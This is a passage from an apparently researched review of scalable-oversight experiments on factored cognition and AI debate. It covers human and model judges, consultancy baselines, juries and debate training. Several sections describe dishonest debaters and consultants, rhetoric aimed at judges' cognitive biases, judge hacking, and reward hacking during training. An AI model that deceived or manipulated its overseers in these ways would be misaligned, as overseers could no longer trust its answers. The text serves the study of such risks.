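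The project showed that people can supervise a long task in pieces and get useful results. It provided little evidence about how to find the pieces, because a program made every cut by length. Wu and colleagues still considered it an open question which tasks can be split.

### A million steps without an error

Much longer chains of divided work became possible as models improved. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

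At least three calls voted on every move, and voting continued until one answer was three votes ahead. If a call is right with probability *p*, votes are independent and all wrong votes go to the same rival, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.999, a million moves would contain about 1,000 errors without voting, but requiring a three-vote lead for each move cuts the chance of even one error in the whole run to about 0.1%. The system also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. It completed the puzzle without a mistake, using a small, cheap model.

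Ought had wanted to reduce errors in the same way, by giving each piece to several people. But voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. In the film-review experiment, the judges' average estimate was above 50% for most claims, including those the experts had written to be false. More judges like these would have made the wrong verdicts more certain. Voting, as used in the Hanoi result, therefore corrects occasional slips but does not help when a piece misleads nearly everyone who sees it.

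Meyerson and colleagues gave the models a strategy in advance to test whether they could carry out instructions, separately from whether they could find a plan. They wrote that how widely the method applies depends on whether there are important problems that can't be split this way, or whose splits are too hard to find. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models propose the splits and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

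### When models choose the pieces

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to split the task. Their system stores a long text outside the model. The model writes short programs to look through the text and to call other models on selected parts. In one test, the answer depended on comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own. It scored 43.9 when it could write programs but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three.

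More levels did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, dropped from 66 to 44 on questions about large collections of code when it went from no calls to three levels of calls, though it improved on a search task. Zhang and colleagues attributed the losses to the model's frequent programming errors, which spread to lower-level calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the system with two other open models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and badly formatted output.

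Another of their tests bears more directly on whether models can find the right pieces. It used long reasoning problems made of parts that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% on its own, 50.6% when it could divide the work, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, dividing the work without hints cut the success rate from 26% to 5.6%, while dividing it with hints raised the rate only slightly, to 32%.

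Divided systems often look better than they are because they use more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave a single model and several divided systems the same total number of thinking tokens (short pieces of text) to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, a model working alone got 39.0% right, averaged across four models and two sets of questions. A system that split each question into a sequence of steps got 37.6%, and one that handed out subtasks in parallel got 34.2%. The single model was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except one that was too small for useful reasoning.

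Their explanation comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model can see, and *M* the messages that one part of a divided system passes to the next. Since *M* is produced from *C*, it can't contain more information about *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

A perfect reader of the full context can therefore never do worse than someone who reads only the messages. But real models are imperfect readers, and Tran and Kiela expected dividing the work to become competitive when a text is so long or noisy that a single model loses track of it. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gains in this situation.

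Keeping unrelated tasks apart can help even when no long texts are involved. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took tasks that a model had solved individually in three out of three attempts and put several into one prompt. Accuracy fell on every set of tasks except two that needed little reasoning, and almost none of the loss came from running out of room. But these tasks were already separate. Factored cognition has to split problems whose parts affect one another, and the main concern there is losing information between the pieces.

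### Do the model results test the original idea?

Shah had defended factored cognition by arguing that no human trial came near the necessary number of workers. The Hanoi run used at least three million calls, compared with 195 assignments in Ought's unfinished tree, and showed that a very large number of small contributions can add up to a reliable result. This tests only part of the case for factored cognition, because the Hanoi problem has a known procedure and nobody had doubted that it could be cut into small pieces.

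The newer systems are also less strict about context than Ought was. Every Hanoi call received the overall strategy. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the top-level model has the question and can look at any part of the text at any time. The design in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) is closer to Ought's workspaces, because the model solves each subproblem in a separate context and returns only the answer.

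Almost all of these tests used problems with known answers, while Ought was interested in open-ended questions. A bad split may go unnoticed in such questions because, as Barnes explained for iterated amplification, a tree that contains one can look just like a good tree. Stuhlmüller later wrote that his early examples had made the task look easier than it is. They showed how to split particular problems, such as numerical estimates. For problems far beyond the overseer's ability, people would in effect have to write down general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which he thought would be harder to get right.

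Researchers could now run a more direct test cheaply, because Ought published all its film-review arguments together with the judgments. They could have models judge the same arguments, with some models seeing one step, some the whole argument and some the full review. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much dividing the argument worsens judgments, which Ought's own experiment could not separate from other factors.

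## Does debate help people more than simpler help?

OpenAI's team had dropped its baselines in favour of the 90% target, so its physics debates could not show whether judges would have done as well with less help. The researchers who ran human trials from 2022 onwards used baselines again. Some found that debate helped and others that it didn't, in large part because they compared it with different kinds of simpler help.

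### Quotations without arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read stories from QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, using at most 500 characters and one to three quotations from the story. When a judge picked the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

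The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. They saw either the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. About half the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, the judges got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The quotations seem to have helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

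Lack of time probably doesn't explain this, because a pilot with other judges produced virtually the same results with 120 seconds as with 60. Distrust may have contributed, since 21 of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled.

That trial also had no rebuttals, so the next one added them. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used better judges, the top 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. These judges got 74.8% right with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of the differences was significant. When the scoring strongly rewarded judges for abstaining if unsure, they gave a wrong answer 13 to 14% of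 the time, with or without arguments.

### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges could question both debaters and decided after each round whether to continue. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so almost everything they knew by the end came from the debate.

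Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged 4.0.

The study's main result, the ten-point gap, only just reaches significance (p = 0.04). With these sample sizes, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters and the consultant, and found no advantage for debate, with 78% accuracy for debate and 80% for consultancy. These four conditions can be compared in six ways, so one result at p = 0.04 is not very surprising, although this was the comparison they cared most about. The human debates and consultancies also weren't fully matched. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

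Samuel Bowman, the senior researcher on this study, was also the senior researcher on both of the 2022 papers, which had their null results in their titles. It would therefore be unfair to attribute this result to researchers publishing only good news.

The judges' scores look worse than their accuracy. Each judge scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Saying 95% instead scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, so a few confident mistakes cancel out many good verdicts. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Debate judges therefore did slightly better than if they had always said 50% and stopped immediately, and consultancy judges did worse.

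*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a firmer result with models as debaters. Its 21 judges, chosen from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, made 953 judgments on 47 QuALITY questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The difference was significant when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, though on a different set of 24 questions.

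An accuracy of 88% is just short of OpenAI's target. Judges could exceed that target by leaving some questions undecided, as Bowman had suggested. When Khan and colleagues excluded transcript verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were correct.

The researchers also read every transcript that led to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. More skilled models should choose poor quotations less often, but they would presumably also be better at hiding evidence.

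### Stronger debaters and model judges

Khan and colleagues tested that expectation with models as judges. To make debaters and consultants more persuasive, they had each one write up to 32 versions of each speech, and a second model picked the version most likely to win over the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than the one with the wrong answer. Accuracy fell when consultants became more persuasive.

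The best model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% with consultancy, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and answers. It reached about 92% when it could read the story. Model judges also preferred longer arguments, were overconfident, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. People showed these biases less or not at all.

This is encouraging for debate, but choosing the best of a few dozen speeches puts far less pressure on a model than training it to win. The models had also learned to be honest during their ordinary training, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Similarly, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant and only 74% when it was an honest one, possibly because badly told lies are easy to spot. So these results don't remove Irving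 and Askell's worry about weak liars.

### Why the later trials succeeded

Nearly everything about the experiments changed between the null results of 2022 and the later gains. Judges could no longer read the story, debaters were more skilled, debates had more rounds, and judges could ask questions.

Questions probably didn't make the difference, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in debates with and without them. Extra rounds don't seem decisive either, since the study's model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse in longer debates.

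The debaters' skill mattered more. Human judges did worse when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4-Turbo. But skill can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because with plain GPT-4 debating, judges' accuracy was 78% in Michael's study and at least 86% in Khan's first pilot with people. The prompts, the judges' training and the questions all differed. Michael and colleagues had kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, which are harder to settle with one good quotation.

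Verified quotations were essential in the later trials, but the judges in 2022 had quotations too, and could click on one to see it in the story. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by removing either the quotations or the arguments from debates judged by a model. Accuracy fell when they removed the quotations, because a liar could invent a different story, and rose above the level of the full debate when they removed the arguments. The 2022 crowdworkers had shown the same pattern, more weakly. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

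The two remaining differences are probably the important ones. First, the later trials hid the story from judges, and nearly any honest evidence helps a judge who can't see the text. In the one-round trial, people could already get 68% of the questions right by searching the text, so an argument could help only if it contained something they couldn't quickly find themselves. Second, the 2022 trials compared debate with quotations alone, while the later ones compared it with a single adviser who might be lying.

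A direct test would hide the story from two groups of people and give one group the full debates and the other only the quotations from both sides. Neither Michael's group nor Khan's ran this test with human judges. People in the successful trials may therefore have benefited mainly from well-chosen evidence, and the arguing may have done little more than give each side a reason to find it.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

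A debate judge always hears a case for the right answer, which is missing from half of all consultancies. This gives the judge an advantage even if the debaters never respond to each other.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a tougher comparison called double consultancy. The judge reads two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. Any further gain from debate must then come from rebuttal, which the theory of debate relies on. The human trials with a hidden story did not include this condition. The one-round trial of 2022 came close, and its paired arguments did not help.

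The even split between honest and dishonest advisers also makes consultancy look weak. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained in the ordinary way on human ratings may be right more than half the time.

Data from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, show how much depends on this. They had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. When the consultant was arguing for the truth, however, they were right 84% of the time, and when it was not, only 37%. If a consultant is right with probability *q*, the judges' expected accuracy is

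0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*),

which passes 70% once *q* is above about 0.7. On these claims, a single adviser that was right three times out of four would have served people better than debate.

The calculation assumes that judges would treat a mostly reliable adviser the same way as one that lies half the time. They would probably trust the reliable one more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The calculation also assumes that an honest mistake misleads people as much as a deliberate argument for something false.

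Still, the trial suggests that debate is useful when a judge has no sure way of telling whether an adviser is honest. Judges who depended on one adviser were 84% accurate when the adviser was honest and 37% accurate when it wasn't. Debate gave 70% accuracy without the judge having to know beforehand whom to trust. A lab with good reason to trust its model would therefore lose accuracy by switching to debate, while a lab that suspects its model of misleading people would gain a lot. Research on scalable oversight is mostly concerned with the second case, so comparing debate with consultancy is a reasonable stress test, but it is a poor way to estimate what labs would gain over the methods they already use.

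### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their topic because people have a stake in the answers, which they don't with an unfamiliar science-fiction story. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. All the judges gave a verdict before and after the session.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges, whose general views were already right, and by 4.7 among sceptics, though the second difference was not significant (p = 0.2). The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0%, while it raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer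 in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

So in this study debate was valuable partly because it did less damage. Judges were 61 to 63% accurate without any help, and debate improved on that by seven points, less than the headline gap of ten. Rahman and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges, which reached 78.5% when prompted with the backgrounds and beliefs of people like the participants, and 69.8% without such a prompt.

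In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 507 people, who each judged one session. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. There was no hidden text to quote from, so judges had to rely on the arguments and what they already knew.

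Accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among 92 debate judges, the number of right answers rose from 38 to 53, while among 80 consultancy judges it fell from 41 to 39. These groups are small enough to leave room for doubt. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and well below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who start with an unlucky set of answers tend to improve when they answer again. Guessing would produce 53 or more right answers out of 92 about 9% of the time. Neither that result nor the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy would be statistically significant.

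Other groups in the same trial make the result more convincing. Two more groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests. Across all three groups, though, correct answers rose from 157 to 190 out of 324, or from 48% to 59%. Because the combined starting level was close to chance, an unluckily low start can't explain this gain of about ten points.

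Carro and colleagues also claimed that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, a person might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy in this condition rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction). They based their claim on the final score, which was nearly the same as in ordinary debate. But the uncertainty on that comparison ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

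The model judges had a different problem, because most had already learned the facts and debate could reduce their confidence in them. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84% to 77%.

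Carro and colleagues also prompted model judges to start with a true or false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. They had instructed the judges both to stay in character and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some may have been staying in character.

Khan's model judges gained 28 points from debate over an unhidden question, while Carro's usually gained nothing. The obvious reason for the difference is that a text was hidden from Khan's judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate does not reliably beat direct answering when judges can see everything the debaters see. People in Carro's trial improved without a hidden text, which is the best evidence so far that debate can do more for a human judge than pass on missing information. The evidence is not strong, because the debaters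 knew a lot that the participants didn't. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements without having experts verify them.

### When one side uses misleading rhetoric

Most of these trials had debaters argue as well as they could, but did not have them exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could do this successfully, using debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In most versions, one side's speeches contained rhetoric aimed at a common bias, such as the tendency to trust technical jargon or to mistake length for quality. That side accused the real culprit in some versions and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

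The rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues tested four kinds, with estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant by itself, so the trial can't show which kind moves verdicts most.

Liu and colleagues chose the 68 dialogues by first having six language models judge every candidate. They kept a manipulated dialogue only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The selection is quite realistic as a warning about debate training, because training would also keep whatever worked on the judge, and a trained debater could search through far more than 64 dialogues.

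In a real debate, though, both sides could use the same tricks. If the tricks work equally well for truth and falsehood, they may partly cancel out, leaving judges with a noisier debate instead of a biased one. Liu and colleagues gave the rhetoric to only one side at a time, so they could not test whether this happens.

Participants who spotted the manipulation resisted it better. The 88 who correctly identified the biased side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. These participants may simply have been more careful readers, but a checklist that directs judges to the evidence would be easy to test.

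Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may just have had a more obvious culprit. If speaking order caused the gap, it looks like a much bigger problem than rhetoric. Running the same debates in reverse order would show whether it did.

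### The results side by side

The trials differ too much to rank their accuracies, but we can compare how far debate was ahead of the alternative in each one.

| Study | Judges | Without help | With simpler help | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 crowdworkers with 90 seconds to search the story | 68% | 73% (quotations) | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers with up to five minutes | Not tested | 75% (quotations) | 72% |
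| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 19 participants, story hidden | Close to guessing | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges, story hidden | 60% | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with views on COVID-19 | 61–63% | 60% (consultancy) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 of 507 participants, unfamiliar science | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% (consultancy) | 58% |
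| Liu and colleagues | 369 participants, detective stories | Not tested | Not tested | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side using biased rhetoric |

Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points in four trials with different debaters, judges and subjects. That agreement is more persuasive than any single trial's significance level, and it answers much of the objection that the first positive result was a fluke. Debate had no lead over quotations alone in the two trials that compared them, although judges in both could read the story. Only Khan's judges came near the reliability that Barnes wanted, and they had quotations they could check and questions that a short passage could often settle.

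### Juries

All these trials measured judges one at a time, and several judges might do better. If each judge is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.88, this gives 96%. Khan and colleagues found roughly this when they pooled verdicts on the same question. They reached 95 to 98% with up to six verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges. They could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected careless judging or evened out the quality of the debates.

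Juries are also a proposed defence against judge hacking, or winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right. Carro and colleagues took up a proposal by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026). That proposal argued on theoretical grounds that a judge's predictable errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

When Carro and colleagues combined their participants' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the highest final scores in the human trial, though they come from reanalyzing data from people already counted in the other results. Groups that discussed a debate for three to ten minutes did not improve, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

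Discussion among models could be harmful. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

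Diversity among judges matters because voting only protects against a trick that works on some of them and not others. Suppose each judge is right 55% of the time, and a piece of rhetoric lowers this to 46% for all of them, about the size of the effect in Liu's trial. By the formula, the accuracy of a three-judge majority then drops from 57% to 44%, which is a bigger loss than any single judge's, and a larger jury would lose even more. Carro's debaters argued for fixed positions and weren't trained to win over a jury, so we don't yet know how many tricks would work on all judges rather than only some.

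## Do results improve when models judge and are trained to debate?

The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, but most later experiments only prompted them to argue. A prompted model has never been rewarded for fooling the judge, whereas a model trained through debate may have been rewarded for it thousands of times.

Training also has a different goal. The trials with people measured how often judges picked the right answer, but a lab that trains a model wants the model itself to give better answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe an experiment at Google DeepMind in the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training one model on another model's ratings.) They use the judge's verdicts only as rewards, and they keep only the trained model's first answer, discarding the rest of the debate.

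Rewards can be useful even if most verdicts are wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42,

which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right answer still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the model towards right answers. Training stops giving any guidance when the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

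### The first training runs

Anthropic reported an early attempt to train debaters in 2023. Two copies of a Claude 2 model argued for competing answers to QuALITY questions before a judge model that could not see the passage. Neither debater saw the other's argument, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Reinforcement learning made the debaters more persuasive, but judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters.

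The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as the researchers trained it on questions with known answers. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67% on new questions, so the first judge had learned to use arguments better. This result is useful, but the training required correct answers, which nobody has for the problems debate is meant for. A lab would have to train the judge on easier problems and hope that the skill carried over.

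*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a clearer gain from training the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from two earlier studies, and it stayed fixed while a small Llama model learned to win debates. The judge's accuracy on 433 QuALITY questions rose by four percentage points. Training the same Llama model as a consultant made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

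After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained one (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the training judge.

Rebuttal contributed little to these results. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, which allows no rebuttal. They were equally accurate when debates had only one round. As in the human trials with a hidden story, the benefit seems to have come mostly from well-chosen evidence on both sides.

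Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether prompted debate helps when there is no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and four models served as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but on questions without a hidden text it hardly beat letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone.

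They also let a model choose which answer to defend, as it would in training. When a lone consultant chose a wrong answer, the judge usually accepted it. Judges caught many more of these mistakes when an opponent argued back, though they also rejected somewhat more right answers. Training would reinforce the mistakes that judges accept, which is a reason to expect more from debate in training than the accuracy figures suggest.

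### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Most of the 2026 experiments use a game that is closer to this situation. One model, the proposer, writes an answer to a problem. Another model, the critic, comments on it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge can read the whole problem, so the critic has to do more than pass on hidden facts.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this game in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* to test when a critic helps. They prompted the models without training them. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the comparison was a proposer defending its own answer without a critic. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Their online post *When does debate help a weak judge?* added competition mathematics.

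They scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for right answers combines the judge's precision and recall in recognising them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so it penalises judges who accept every answer. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

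| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Answer and its defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
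| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate did significantly better than the one-sided defence in five of the eight cases. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw the answer with no arguments. The defence had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers, and the critic only reversed this effect. In the other four cases, which involve the three strongest pairs of models, debate beat both the one-sided defence and the answer alone.

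Elasky and colleagues examined the programming and puzzle debates and concluded that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They describe a floor, the level of ability at which judges start to check. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the judges in the three strongest pairs had worked through the problem themselves at least 78% of the time, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one.

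A judge's ability to solve the problems itself doesn't determine whether it meets this floor. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself and benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. This is encouraging for a method meant to help judges with problems they can't solve, provided they can still check a specific objection. But the same two pairs lacked both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

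It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked for themselves. Their scores were within three points of the critic's. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fell on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

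Copying a better critic works well as long as the critic is honest, and this game did not reward critics for dishonesty. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented that the game sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and not like adversarial debate, and worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. The reply reported gains in plain accuracy of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five cases, but accepted that the game was not adversarial. Testing critics that try to win was left for later work.

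### Picking the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, used best-of-*N* sampling to imitate a critic that tries to win, without training a model. This method draws several responses from a model and keeps the one that does best with the judge. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. In some tests, the model also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. The full set took more than 50,000 calls and cost about $500 per problem.

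The researchers could then vary how hard each player tried to win. Rank 50 solutions from worst to best by the judge's score. If someone draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the solution at rank *r* comes out with probability

(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

The top solution has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw and an 18% chance of appearing in ten. For the critic, the same rule favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most.

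When the proposer tried to win and there was no critic, its chosen programs convinced the judge more often but worked less often. Adding a typical critique of each program largely removed this problem, and choosing the most damaging critique instead made almost no difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions. A critic also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs, although rebuttals made the choice of proofs worse. Grid puzzles did not have this problem, since choosing solutions by the judge's score alone already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. For both proofs and puzzles, the most damaging critique was hardly more useful than a typical one.

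If this holds in general, debate training needs a critic but not one that learns to win, which removes much of the reason for having two models compete. Arcadia Alignment did not draw that conclusion. The main results cover 28 problems, the estimates become noisier as the critic tries harder, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to exploit an ordinary critic. A follow-up comment reported that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest critique added little except in programming debates with rebuttals. Part of the benefit of debate may therefore come from averaging a noisy judge's scores.

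One of the examples also shows that a winning critique need not be accurate. The problem asked how many random steps someone needs on average to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula. In a very small case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. Reaching one end takes one step, and returning to the middle takes another. From there, the expected number of steps *E* to reach the other end satisfies

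*E* = 1 + ½(1 + *E*),

because half the time the walker goes to the wrong end and has to come back. So *E* is 3 and the total is 5. The proposer's formula gives 6, so it is wrong. The critique that completely convinced the judge said the right number was 4. Arcadia Alignment presented this as a successful counterexample. The verdict was correct, but the judge had accepted a false calculation to get there.

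### A critic that learned to win

Reinforcement learning can find tactics that would rarely appear among 50 samples. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, discuss a concurrent experiment in which this happened. Copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played the proposer and the critic on competition mathematics, and a much smaller Llama model was the judge.

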